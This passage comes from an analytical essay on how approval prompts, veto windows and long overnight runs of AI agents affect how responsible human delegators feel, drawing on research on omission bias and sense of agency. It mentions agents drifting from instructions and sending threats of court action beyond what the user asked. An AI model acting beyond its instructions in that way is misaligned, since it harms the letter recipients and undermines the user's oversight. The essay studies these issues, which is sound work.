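The manager might choose between approving a plan to send reminders to everyone more than thirty days late and approving twenty letters one at a time. The plan gives her a real decision about whether to threaten people with court at all, and if she rewrites it, the whole campaign may feel more like hers. But the plan doesn't name the customer who has already paid. When he complains, she may feel responsible for the decision to threaten late payers but much less responsible for threatening him. If she had approved the letters one at a time, she would have had the chance to see his name, though she might have stopped reading by the twentieth letter.

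Many users choose the broader permission when they can. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give such blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

### Does a habitual approval feel like a decision?

If people approve 97% of prompts and miss most of the dangerous ones, approving may stop feeling like a decision, and they may feel little responsibility for what follows. The figures on clicks can't confirm this inference, because someone can approve a command without reading it and still feel responsible for the result.

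The two accounts of the sense of agency differ on what the manager would feel if she approved a letter unread. On the comparator account, habit could even strengthen her sense of agency, because the "sent" message becomes easier to predict. She should feel little agency on the inference account, because she hadn't thought about this letter before it was sent. The accounts could both be right if she feels that she produced the "sent" message but not the threat the customer received.

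She may judge her responsibility differently later, when the customer complains and she can look up the record showing that she approved the letter. If she approved it without reading the prompt, she could feel more responsible than if there had been no prompt, because she could have stopped the letter and didn't. Or she might think that nobody can read fifty prompts a day and blame whoever designed the system.

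In interviews, one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that there was "no way" to go through all the permission requests, attributing the lack of checking to the workload. Another person, interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues, admitted to knowingly accepting work without evaluating it and called this "more of a discipline problem", which sounds like accepting the blame.

In the drone experiment, supervisors who could select only one action decided faster and felt less responsible. Removing the alternatives could have caused both effects, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people who have a real choice but approve out of habit, without thinking, also feel less responsible.

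## Does it matter whether the user must approve or may only veto?

An approval prompt and a veto notice can show the manager the same letter and the same "stop" button. They differ in the default, which is what happens if she does nothing.

Engineers have long treated approval and veto as separate schemes. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from a person who does everything herself (level 1) to a computer that acts and ignores her (level 10). Approval and veto are adjacent levels in the middle of the scale.

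| Level | What the computer does | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | The agent drafts a letter, and the manager sends it herself |
| 5 | Acts only if the person approves | The agent sends the letter once she says yes |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The agent sends the letter at half past ten unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The agent sends the letter and reports that it has done so |

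In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell match level 5 to what aviation researchers call management by consent, and level 6 to management by exception.

A veto window might lower felt responsibility for the following reasons:

1. A person who lets the window lapse omits to act, whereas a person who approves acts.
2. People judge a harmful omission less severely than an equally harmful action.
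3. They judge their own omissions in the same way.

If all this is right, the manager should feel less responsible for a threatening letter she failed to stop than for one she approved.

### Is a lapse an omission?

When the manager lets the window lapse, she does nothing, and the letter would have gone out even if she had been at lunch. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) found in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* that both features matter to people. In one of their scenarios, readers imagined being a soldier who escapes a difficult mission because a radio message never arrives. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it alone. In another, he is blocking the antenna and stays where he is, though the message would have arrived if he had been somewhere else. He does nothing in either case, but 14 of 27 readers thought it worse to block the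 antenna.

The letter is like the antenna that already pointed the wrong way only if we ignore that it would not have gone out had the manager never started the agent. Someone who lights a stove and then fails to turn it off has done more than omit something, and the same could be true of a delegator who lets her own agent carry on. This objection is stronger if she chose the veto scheme herself than if her employer imposed it. Silence can also be a form of consent when everyone involved knows that the agent will act unless it is vetoed.

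### How people judge harmful omissions

Spranca and his co-authors gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who knows that his opponent Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or keeps quiet when Ivan orders that dressing. In every comparison, 65% of the students rated keeping quiet as less bad. In a second story, a witness protected a neighbour by either lying to the police or saying nothing, and 68% were more lenient about saying nothing. Only one student, in the tennis story, judged an omission worse. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, found similar leniency towards omissions for all twelve offences they tested.

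One reason to judge inaction leniently is that the person may not have meant any harm. In a second experiment, Spranca and colleagues made John's intention clearer by saying that he was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it unprompted. Of the 33 people who thought John's intention was the same in both endings, only 10 judged the recommendation more immoral. The researchers also made other changes, such as leaving out what happened to Ivan, so the drop from 65% may have several causes.

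People may also judge omissions leniently because an omission leaves little proof that the person made a choice. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) reports experiments in which some people let a victim die and pressed a button that had no effect on the victim but showed they had chosen not to help. Observers judged them as harshly as people who had caused the death directly. This makes the research harder to apply to AI agents, because software can record that the manager opened the notice, scrolled to the end and did nothing, and anyone who sees that record might not be lenient.

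### Do people judge themselves in the same way?

Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to imagine being a doctor, a patient or a health official who could treat an infection or leave it alone. Doing nothing carried a 20% risk of brain damage and treatment a 15% risk, or the other way round. Across both versions, people rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treatment on a scale from −100 to 100. One person who preferred doing nothing even though it was riskier wrote that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Most people still preferred whichever option had the lower risk. They favoured doing nothing when it was riskier in only 13% of comparisons, and treatment when it was riskier in 2%.

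Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so what looks like a preference for inaction might really be a preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron separated the two in *Status-quo and omission biases*, using scenarios in which something changes unless the person acts, as it does in a veto window. People still preferred inaction, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov asked some people how they would feel about an outcome. An act that led to the worse outcome always seemed worse than an omission that did.

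All of these decisions were hypothetical. *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) used real money, and its results suggest that people may also stay silent to avoid punishment. One player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the time ran out, a program gave the taker 85 cents and destroyed the other 15, leaving the owner with nothing. Both players did worse this way than if the taker had taken 90 cents. Even so, 28% of takers let the time run out, and 51% did so when a third player could fine them. In a second experiment, which added the option of an equal split, 21% let the time run out without the threat of a fine and 49% did so with it.

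Running out the clock reduced the fines. In the first experiment, third players deducted an average of 14.4 cents from takers who let the time expire and 20.8 cents from those who openly took 90 cents. When a different group of takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing it, third players deducted 29.9 cents. DeScioli and his co-authors infer that people choose omissions as a strategy to avoid condemnation. Takers might also have hesitated longer when they faced a fine, which would produce more timeouts without any strategy.

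If the strategic explanation is right, the manager might let the window lapse on purpose, because "I missed the notice" is a better excuse than "I approved it". She could still feel as responsible as if she had approved the action. The excuse may not satisfy the customer, since owners in the game judged a lapse about as wrong as openly taking 90 cents.

Another gap in the argument is that people who think they did less wrong may not feel less responsible. A manager who sees watching the agent as her job may feel fully responsible for a letter she failed to stop. Some of Spranca's readers who saw no moral difference between acting and keeping quiet gave a similar reason, such as the witness's duty to tell the truth.

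### What people feel when they choose to do nothing

*Something from nothing* (Weller, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) measured the sense of agency directly. Participants controlled a virtual pinball machine that launched a ball to the left or right. An arrow showed where the ball would go if they did nothing, and pressing a key sent it the other way. On some trials they chose freely, and on others a coloured rectangle indicated whether to press. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they felt that they had caused the ball's movement.

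| What the participant did | Average agency rating |
|---|---|
| Chose to press the key | 76.5 |
| Chose not to press | 57.7 |
| Pressed because the screen said so | 46.8 |
| Did not press because the screen said so | 17.9 |

The 33 people in the analysis felt less agency when they chose to do nothing than when they chose to press, but they still felt a good deal of it. When they were told to do nothing, their ratings were no different from those for a ball that the machine launched by itself in a random direction. A manager whose director has told her not to interfere with the agent may therefore feel very little agency over its letters.

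Ratings of responsibility followed the same pattern. People felt more responsible when they chose freely than when they were instructed, and when they pressed than when they didn't. But they were rating their responsibility for their own action or non-action, not for where the ball went. The manager might likewise accept that she chose to stay silent and still think that the letter was the agent's doing.

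In a second experiment, 34 people chose whether to press a key, and each choice produced its own tone. They judged the tone to be 73 ms early after pressing and 23 ms early after choosing not to press, so some intentional binding occurred even without movement. Their agency ratings were 80.5 points above the baseline after pressing but only 16.5 points above after not pressing, a much bigger gap than in the pinball game. The tone was harder to predict when they did not press, which may have weakened both the binding and the ratings.

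A third experiment, run in two versions, made the timing equally predictable. Binding for non-actions was significant at only one of the three delays in each version. In the non-action trials, participants had moved a mouse cursor onto the words "no keypress" a second or more before the interval began, and so had chosen where the ball would go. Weller and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the intention not to act was the only difference from the baseline trials. Pfister et al. (2021), a later paper from the same laboratory, says more cautiously that deliberate non-actions "may yield" binding.

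These experiments give the best support for the view that a veto window weakens the sense of agency, because people were reporting on choices they had just made. But the outcomes did not matter to anyone. Weller and colleagues expect people to feel more agency over a non-action when the choice is a moral one, but they did not test this.

### A chosen silence and an unread notice

Everyone who kept still in the pinball game had seen the arrow and knew what would follow, but a manager who never opens the notice has made no decision about the letter. On the inference account, she should feel as little agency over it as over a letter she approved unread. Ignorance also matters to people's moral judgements. In another of Spranca's scenarios, someone fails to stop a neighbour's car from rolling down a hill. Of the 20 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 12 thought it relevant that he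 would have done the same if he had not known he could stop it.

She may still blame herself for not reading the notice, particularly if she had muted the agent's messages. But then she feels responsible for a careless habit, not for deciding to threaten this customer. In an in-between case, she might read the notice, mean to decide after a phone call, and come back to find that the agent has sent the letter.

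A log of lapsed veto periods may not show whether the user chose to let an action proceed or missed the notice. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful letters in a year, and each is sent unless a manager vetoes it in time. The manager reads 30 of the notices in time and stops 27 of the letters. The other 73 go out, and the log records them all as identical lapses. She chose to let 3 of those letters go, about 4%, and did not read the notices for the other 70 in time.

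With active approval, the result depends on what she does with the 70 prompts she does not read.

| | Veto window | Approval, and unread prompts wait | Approval, and she clicks "yes" without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters she reads and stops | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Letters she reads and lets through | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unread letters that go out | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| What the log contains | 73 lapses | 3 approvals | 73 approvals |

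Requiring active approval stops the 70 unread letters from going out only if she doesn't approve prompts she hasn't read. If she approves out of habit, just as many letters go out unread, and the log makes it look as though she decided on each one.

Average ratings could also mislead. If she rated her responsibility at 60 out of 100 for each letter she saw and let pass, and at 10 for each one she never saw, her average over the 73 lapses would be about 12. A researcher who compared that with a high average after approvals might conclude that people feel less responsible when they stay silent than when they approve, even though nearly all of the difference came from unread notices.

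### Pilots and drone operators

Aviation researchers have studied both schemes, mainly to see whether people notice problems and perform well. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents in which an instruction from air traffic control led to a conflict. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

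An AI agent also does more than its user expected if it is asked to chase an invoice and threatens to take the customer to court. People can evidently give consent without knowing what they are agreeing to. But Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, so we can't tell from their results whether a veto window would have been better or worse.

Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception in two studies in which one person supervised up to four drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, management by consent had clear advantages over manual control, while the results for management by exception were mixed. In the first study, management by consent gave the best performance and the best situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around her). In the second study, there was no difference.

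Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulation with 12 people, who each supervised four armed drones. At the highest level of automation, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each step so that the operator could veto it. Operators at this level showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to go along with whatever the automation does. None of the lower levels used management by consent, so the experiment cannot show whether operators would have been more critical if the drones had waited for their approval.

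A supervisor with a veto may spend most of her day waiting. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The quote refers to the responsibility a job assigns. None of these experiments shows whether operators with little to do come to feel less responsible.

### How long the window lasts and whether she can undo the action

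A longer window should give the manager a better chance of seeing each notice. If she read 80 of the 100 notices instead of 30, and still stopped nine out of ten of the letters she read about, she would stop 72, let 8 through and miss 20. Of the 28 letters sent, she would have chosen to let 29% through, up from 4%. Her failure to veto a letter would then be better evidence that she had chosen to let it go out, and she would have fewer excuses. But a long window also makes it easier to put the decision off and forget it.

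A short window limits the manager's control even if she reads the notice immediately. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that the letter is a threat but not to find out whether the customer has paid. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a similar dilemma in plans to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and have air traffic controllers manage only the exceptions. A supervisor who steps in immediately may interrupt something harmless, but waiting to be sure may leave too little time to act. If the manager lets the letter go because she had no time to check it, she may reasonably feel less responsible than if she had been given all day.

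If the agent sends the notice to several colleagues, any of whom could object, each might leave it to the others, as bystanders do. People do not seem to think this is a good excuse, though. When Spranca and colleagues varied whether a second witness had also kept quiet about a car accident, only 3 of 27 readers thought it worse to be the sole silent witness.

Email programs that hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send" combine approval with a short chance to veto. Some actions can be undone much later. The user cannot undo a threat once the customer has read it, although she can apologise, but if the agent had only moved the invoice into a folder for overdue accounts, she could move it back the next day. Each hour in which she knew about the mistake and left it alone would be a further omission. Being able to undo an action might therefore make her feel responsible for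 longer. It might also make her less careful beforehand, because she expects to be able to fix any mistake. These effects are conjecture, because the experiments above did not vary whether people could reverse the outcome.

### A click to let the action proceed

A designer could keep the veto window and add a second button, "let it proceed". If the manager was away from her desk, the letter would still go out at half past ten. If she was there, she would have to press one of the two buttons before doing other work. Pressing "let it proceed" would not cause the letter to go out, but it would show that she had seen the notice and chosen not to stop it. In the earlier example, the log would contain 3 decisions and 70 unanswered notices instead of 73 lapses.

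The experiments with the button that had no effect suggest that other people would judge the manager more harshly if she had clicked. Her own feeling of responsibility may change less. In Weller's third experiment, people recorded their choice not to act by moving the mouse, much as the manager would by clicking. Their agency ratings then averaged 48.2 in one version and 37.9 in the other, compared with 72.4 and 73.8 when they chose to press the key and pressed it. The click could therefore expose the manager to more blame without making her feel much more responsible or giving her any more control than the veto alone. She might also start to click out of habit.

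### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The aviation experiments dealt with detection, awareness and performance. None of the 2026 studies of AI agents in the previous section compared active approval with a veto window and asked people how responsible they felt. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one of four versions of a task in which an agent sends payment demands to other participants, with everyone seeing the same notice.

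| Condition | If the person does nothing | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Active approval | The demand waits | "Approve" and "stop" |
| Veto window | The demand goes out after two minutes | "Stop" |
| Veto window with a click | The demand goes out after two minutes | "Let it proceed" and "stop" |
| Notice only | The demand goes out after two minutes | None |

The last condition would show what people feel when they know about the demand but have no power over it. In each condition, half the participants would have to answer a question about the demand before continuing, to show they had read it. The others could ignore the notice. One demand would look correct but turn out to be a mistake that costs the recipient money. Nobody could have spotted the mistake, so nearly everyone who read that demand should let it through. This would keep the researchers from comparing careful people who stopped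 it with careless people who didn't.

Participants would separately rate how responsible they felt for the recipient's loss, how responsible they felt for not preventing it, and how much they had caused and controlled the outcome. They could also give up part of their own payment to compensate the recipient, which would show whether they were willing to act on their ratings. The researchers could test for strategic silence by telling half the participants that the recipient would see the log and could fine them. Intentional binding would be less useful because it is timed from a movement, and someone who lets the window lapse doesn't make one. The researchers could repeat the experiment with windows of different lengths and with demands that participants could withdraw.

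If silence itself weakens felt responsibility, people who had to read the demand should feel less responsible when they could only veto it than when they had to approve it. If the cause is that people don't read the notices, this difference should appear only among those who were free to ignore them. If people use silence mainly as an excuse, they should let more demands go through without responding when the recipient can fine them, but give up just as much of their payment in private as people who clicked "approve".

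## Does felt responsibility fade when the outcome comes hours later?

A veto notice is useful only if the manager is there to read it. Suppose she tells the agent at ten in the evening to chase the unpaid invoices, and then goes to bed. The agent emails fourteen customers and leaves her a report. At nine the next morning, a customer who paid last week rings to complain. She has to connect his complaint with an instruction she typed eleven hours ago and an email she has never seen.

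Some software developers already start agents and see the results hours later. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started a coding agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before accepting. His team also has agents study its driving software's mistakes overnight, draft a proposal, run experiments and build on the results. At work, Zhou keeps three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to.

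Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic, which sells the agent, so it shows that people work this way but not how often it goes wrong. Its only remark about responsibility comes from Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the technology company Gusto, who said that "you're still responsible for what happens". He was explaining why he checks every step of his most sensitive work, and he usually runs the agent for about twenty minutes at a time, not for hours. His remark is also about who is responsible, not how responsible he feels.

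A long run differs from a short one in at least four ways, any of which could make the manager feel less responsible in the morning.

| What grows during a long run | In the invoice case | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Eleven hours pass between her instruction and the complaint | The agent writes the letter at once but sends it in the morning |
| Steps in between | The agent reads the ledger, sorts the debtors, looks up old emails, and drafts and sends the letters | The agent takes forty fixed steps in a minute instead of four |
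| Choices she did not foresee | The agent decides that two late payments justify a threat of court | The run is equally long, but she settles this question beforehand |
| Forgetting | She can't remember whether she told the agent to be firm | Her instruction stays in view all evening |

If researchers compared a one-minute run with an overnight run, all four factors would change at once, so any of them could explain a drop in felt responsibility.

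### What delay does to judgements of cause

Most research on delay is about whether people can tell that one thing causes another. *Delay and Knowledge Mediation in Human Causal Reasoning* (Buehner, 2002) describes an experiment by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989). Participants pressed the space bar as often as they liked for a fixed time, then judged how strongly pressing it made a triangle flash on the screen. Each press had a 75% chance of producing a flash, and the triangle never flashed without a press. The delay between press and flash ranged from 0 to 16 seconds.

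The longer the delay, the weaker people thought the effect of pressing the space bar was. When the delay exceeded two seconds, they rated the effect no higher than participants did in control conditions where pressing the bar did nothing. If this finding applied directly to delegation, people would not think they had caused anything an agent did overnight.

There are good reasons to doubt that it applies. The participants had to discover whether the space bar did anything, whereas the manager can read in the report that the agent wrote the letter on her instruction. Shanks and his co-authors acknowledged that participants also expected computers to respond immediately. In two experiments, Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, found that how much a delay impaired causal judgement depended on how long people expected the effect to take.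 In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams* (2009), they found that gaps of up to four seconds no longer impaired causal learning once people knew that a delay was possible.

Buehner and May also criticised the original procedure because it gave people weaker evidence at longer delays. Someone who keeps pressing a key while she waits will see some flashes just after presses that did not cause them. So part of the apparent effect of delay may come from confusion about which press caused which flash.

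Even young children can accept a delay between cause and effect if they see a reason for it. In a 1976 experiment by Mendelson and Shultz, which Buehner describes, children aged four to seven watched an experimenter drop marbles into two holes in a box. A bell in another box rang five seconds after every marble that went into hole A. On some trials a marble went into hole B just before the bell rang, but a marble in hole B alone did not ring the bell. When a rubber tube seemed to connect the boxes, the children preferred A as the cause. Without the tube, they mostly chose B. The tube made it plausible that a marble needed time to reach the bell. The manager also has a reason to expect a delay, because she knows that her agent needs time to work through the ledger.

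Delay may matter more when nothing identifies the agent as the cause. Suppose several customers stop ordering from the company but don't mention the letters. Buehner and May suggest that people have a time window in which they credit an effect to a particular cause, and that they attribute anything later to something else. They express the strength of a causal relation as a difference between two probabilities:

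Δ*P* = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

Suppose the manager runs the agent every other working day for forty working days, and the company loses a customer on the working day after 15 of the 20 runs, but at no other time. If she links each loss to the previous day's run, Δ*P* is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. If she considers only same-day events, she sees no losses on days with a run and 15 losses on the 20 days without one. Δ*P* is then −0.75, and she might conclude that the agent helps her keep customers. Buehner and May's account predicts that a long enough delay can make a cause seem to prevent its own effect.

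They tested the account with a film of a tank driving over disks on the ground. Explosions followed immediately, or after two or five seconds, and the instructions mentioned that unseen aircraft might also be dropping bombs. With a delay, people generally attributed the explosions less to the disks and more to other causes. This shift was smaller if they had first seen that no explosions happened without the disks. Watching the delayed explosions for longer did not reduce the shift.

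Buehner and May also reinterpret an earlier experiment by Shanks and Dickinson, in which one key made a triangle flash immediately and another made it flash after four seconds. People rated the immediate key as more effective than it was, perhaps because they credited it with some of the flashes the slower key caused. By the same process, a manager who raised her prices this morning might blame the new prices for customers she lost because of last night's letters.

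These experiments tested delays of seconds rather than hours, and they measured beliefs about causes. They suggest that a delay can keep a delegator from noticing her part in an outcome, but not that she will feel less responsible once she knows about it. If she expected the agent to take all night and its report connects the letter to her instruction, we don't expect the delay alone to make much difference to how responsible she feels.

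### Why binding cannot settle the question

Researchers doubt that intentional binding, a measure of perceived time, can detect changes in the sense of agency when the outcome comes more than a few seconds after the action. Caspar and colleagues faced this problem in the scanner part of their 2022 study of commanders and intermediaries. They needed 2.5 to 6 seconds between the button press and the outcome to separate the brain's response to the victim's pain from the activity involved in pressing. They considered these gaps too long for interval estimates, so they measured binding only in the EEG study. They cite a 2009 paper as showing that changes in the sense of agency no longer affect time estimates when the gap exceeds four seconds.

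They cite *Magnitude estimation reveals temporal binding at super-second intervals* (Humphreys and Buehner, 2009). Its abstract emphasises that binding occurs over much longer intervals than researchers had explored before, and does not mention a limit. *The influence of perceived causation on judgments of time* (Faro, McGill and Hastie, 2013) cites the same paper for binding at intervals of "up to 4 s". Four seconds may only be the longest interval at which binding has been shown, not the longest at which it occurs.

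Results at shorter delays are also inconsistent. According to *Intended outcome expands in time*, binding usually weakens as the delay approaches one second. In the flight simulator, however, Berberian and colleagues found no binding at 750 ms, the shortest delay they tested, but did find it at longer delays. They suggest that each task has its own window for binding, which may depend on the delays people are used to. They compare this to rats, which learn to avoid a food most easily when illness follows after a normal time for digestion.

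The manager's eleven hours are almost ten thousand times as long as four seconds. She slept through most of them, so she had no experience of the interval that could seem shorter or longer. If a researcher asked her how long it had lasted, she would work it out from the clock. Even if binding occurred over such a period, it might reflect only her belief that one event caused the other. Dewey and Knoblich note that binding at delays of more than a second is outside the range in which the brain's predictions about movement are thought to operate.

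Ratings don't have this limit, but researchers have mostly collected them after short delays too. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, people became less likely to report "it was me" as the delay increased from 100 to 600 ms. The drop was steeper when the outcome was delayed than when the movement of a virtual hand was. By contrast, the review *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* describes an experiment in which people still attributed a movement to themselves at delays of up to 1,100 ms.

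In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) asked people to steer a dot that responded late to their movements. Longer lags made the dot harder to steer, and participants felt less in control. They also felt more in control after they succeeded, although success depended on whether the target happened to be white or blue when the dot arrived. The manager isn't steering anything overnight, so a lag cannot weaken her control in this way, but what she finds in the morning could still change how much control she thinks she had.

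### More steps, or more decisions by someone else?

Caspar and colleagues introduce their 2022 study with the history of mass killings, in which dividing an operation among many people made it easier to carry out. In their view, each person involved can feel that the others are partly responsible. They also cite Cui and colleagues (2015), who found weaker empathy-related brain responses when a participant's action was only one of the causes of a victim's pain.

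In a chain of people, each additional step usually adds someone who could have refused. An AI agent can take forty steps, such as opening files and copying addresses, without making any choice that matters to the customer. If extra steps reduce felt responsibility only when they add someone else's decisions, those forty steps should make little difference.

In the 2018 shock experiments, commanders felt much less responsible when the executor could ignore their instruction than when she had to obey it. Both conditions had the same number of steps, so that cannot explain the drop, though a difference in pay might.

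If an AI agent's discretion has the same effect, the manager could feel less responsible for what it does even without an overnight run. Kunsman works in short sessions, but he told Vorwerck that the agent had once been "drifting from what I'd originally asked".

It also matters whether she could have foreseen the choice. The people who denied causing a movement in Didion and colleagues' game could not have predicted it, because the computer picked the direction at random. But the manager may have learned from earlier runs that her agent threatens court action whenever a customer ignores two reminders. In that case, she could have expected a letter like this one even if she did not think about this customer last night, and she might hold herself responsible for not forbidding it.

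A long run gives the agent more chances to do something unexpected, but most of those surprises may have nothing to do with a particular letter. Suppose the agent makes a hundred choices overnight and the manager would have predicted only forty. If the letter to this customer depended on two of those forty, the sixty she would not have predicted do not excuse her. She could still feel less responsible if she thinks of the night's work as a whole, because most of it was not what she had in mind. An average rating for the whole run could therefore be misleading about any one letter.

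### Does causing something make it seem more recent?

People judge events to be closer together in time when they believe that one caused the other. So if a manager says that last night's instruction feels like a long time ago and that she does not feel responsible for the letter, the distance in time may have weakened her sense of responsibility, but the instruction may also feel distant because she does not see it as the cause of the letter.

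*Perceived Causality as a Cue to Temporal Distance* (Faro and colleagues, 2005) first showed, in three experiments with historical events, that people judge events to be closer in time when they see them as causally related. For example, people judge the time between the launch of Sputnik and the first Moon landing to be shorter than the time between Sputnik and the Woodstock festival, although the landing and the festival were within weeks of each other. Events also seemed closer when participants read an expert's opinion that the events were causally related, or imagined a connection themselves.

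The participants had caused none of these events. In a later experiment by Faro, described in the review, people judged the effects of their own action. Participants chewed gum, took an alertness test and were falsely told that their score had improved. Some were then told that the gum improves alertness, and others that it does not. The first group thought the gum had taken less time to work.

Participants formed these beliefs after the interval had passed, so the result cannot be due to how they experienced the interval at the time. But people who had just learned that the gum did nothing may not have known how to answer when asked how quickly it worked. The experiment also covered minutes rather than a night.

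If the manager accepts that she caused the letter, the evening before might seem more recent to her, while blaming the agent might make it seem further away. A correlation between how distant an instruction feels and how responsible people feel could not show which came first, and each may well affect the other. Kyung, Menon and Trope (2009) cite earlier research suggesting that how distant a past event feels can influence judgements of culpability and blame. They also emphasise that the same event can feel close at one time and distant at another. Researchers could therefore keep the actual delay constant and vary only how distant the instruction feels.

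### Check-ins, reminders and renewed authorisation

For long runs, a designer could have the agent check in while it works, repeat the original instruction with the result, or ask for authorisation again before it does anything that affects other people. None of the studies described above measured felt responsibility after any of these steps, but some of the experiments give reasons to expect an effect.

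Buehner describes experiments by Reed in which a row of Xs filled the gap when a press was going to make the triangle flash after a delay. People then judged the effect of pressing more accurately, although the instructions never mentioned the Xs. Buehner points out that the Xs gave immediate feedback, so arguably there was no longer a real delay. If the agent checked in at eleven in the evening to say it had started on the ledger, that might likewise help the manager connect her instruction with what follows, but she still wouldn't know who was about to receive a threat.

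A more informative message might read, "Three customers have ignored two reminders, so I plan to mention court." She would then know about a choice she hadn't foreseen, and if she could still stop the letters, the message would also work as a veto notice. Neither message helps if she is asleep. Check-ins also remove part of the appeal of long runs. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that employees were relieved not to have to "monitor their agents for hours on end".

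Repeating the instruction mainly counters forgetting. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) describes an experiment by Moore, Wegner and Haggard in which people heard a high or low tone, then moved and heard another tone. Binding was stronger when the two tones matched, and the match mattered more when the movement was involuntary. This suggests that having the outcome in mind beforehand may matter most when people do not carry out the action themselves. A reminder in the morning comes too late to have this effect, but one shown just before the agent sent the letters might have it.

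A reminder could also make the manager feel less responsible. If she wrote only "chase the unpaid invoices", seeing those words next to a threat of court might convince her that the agent went too far. But if she wrote "be as firm as you need to be", she could no longer tell herself that the threat had nothing to do with her. A reminder should therefore aim to help her judge what she authorised. It should quote her exact words, since a summary by the agent might make its choices look closer to her request than they were.

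The agent could read the ledger and draft the letters overnight, then wait for the manager to approve them in the morning. This would do more than refresh her memory, because she would also be renewing her authorisation. Zhou's agent similarly did seven hours of work on pull requests but left him to decide whether to accept it when he returned. He also reviews the agent's comments on his colleagues' code before they go out. The manager at Garner Health has set his agent not to send emails or Slack messages without his approval.

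With this arrangement, the letter goes out only seconds after the manager's last decision, and she can see choices she did not foresee the night before. But she may approve all fourteen letters before her first meeting without reading them. For work that cannot wait until morning, she could give the agent permission that expires after a certain number of letters, or before it uses a kind of threat she has not approved.

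People might feel more responsible after renewing their authorisation because they had more information and another chance to stop the letters, so this result would not prove that the delay had made them feel less responsible. To isolate the effect of time, researchers could have everyone approve the same finished letter, with no further chance to stop it, and then send it either immediately or the next morning.

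## Do accountability instructions and sign-off rules make people feel more responsible?

Suppose the director wants the manager to take more care over the fourteen letters her agent drafted overnight. He could tell her that each letter is her own decision. He could warn her that the next complaint will cost her a bonus. Or he could add a "Reviewed by" line to the approval form, with her name filled in automatically when she clicks.

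Telling her that the letters are her decision is meant to make her feel more responsible for them. The threat to her bonus makes her afraid of blame, so she may protect herself instead of the customer. The line on the form records a name, and she may hardly notice it.

Accountability is people's expectation that they will have to justify their conduct to someone who can reward or penalise them. It can therefore make them feel more responsible, more afraid of blame, or both. A sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that they have reviewed and accept a decision or piece of work.

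### When accountability improves judgement

In a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically under certain conditions:

- They learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion.
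- They do not know what their audience thinks.
- The audience cares about how they reach the decision, and not only about how it turns out.

It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, knows the subject and has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who learn only after making a decision that they must explain it tend to look for reasons why they were right. If the director asks about the threatening letter only after the customer has complained, the manager may recall, to defend it, that this customer has paid late before. If he had told her on Monday that he would ask, she could have put the same effort into checking the bank statement.

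People who know what their audience wants to hear can save themselves trouble by saying it. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, he assumed that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. In an experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing*, employees of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

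Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who must report to someone else may anticipate how much that person values an algorithm's advice. If the director admires the new agent, the manager may find it safer to approve its letters than to explain why she overruled it. If he distrusts it, she may reject even good letters to avoid having to explain why she approved them.

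People who answer only for outcomes are judged on results that depend partly on luck and that they can't go back and change. They may defend a failing decision because abandoning it would mean admitting a mistake. If the manager has to answer for her process instead, she can do something useful, such as check when somebody last updated the ledger. She also has less to fear if she did everything she reasonably could and the customer complained anyway.

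These conditions concern the quality of people's judgement. Lerner and Tetlock leave open whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say they think. A careful decision can come from feeling responsible or from fear of looking careless. Hall (2015) lists harms from accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

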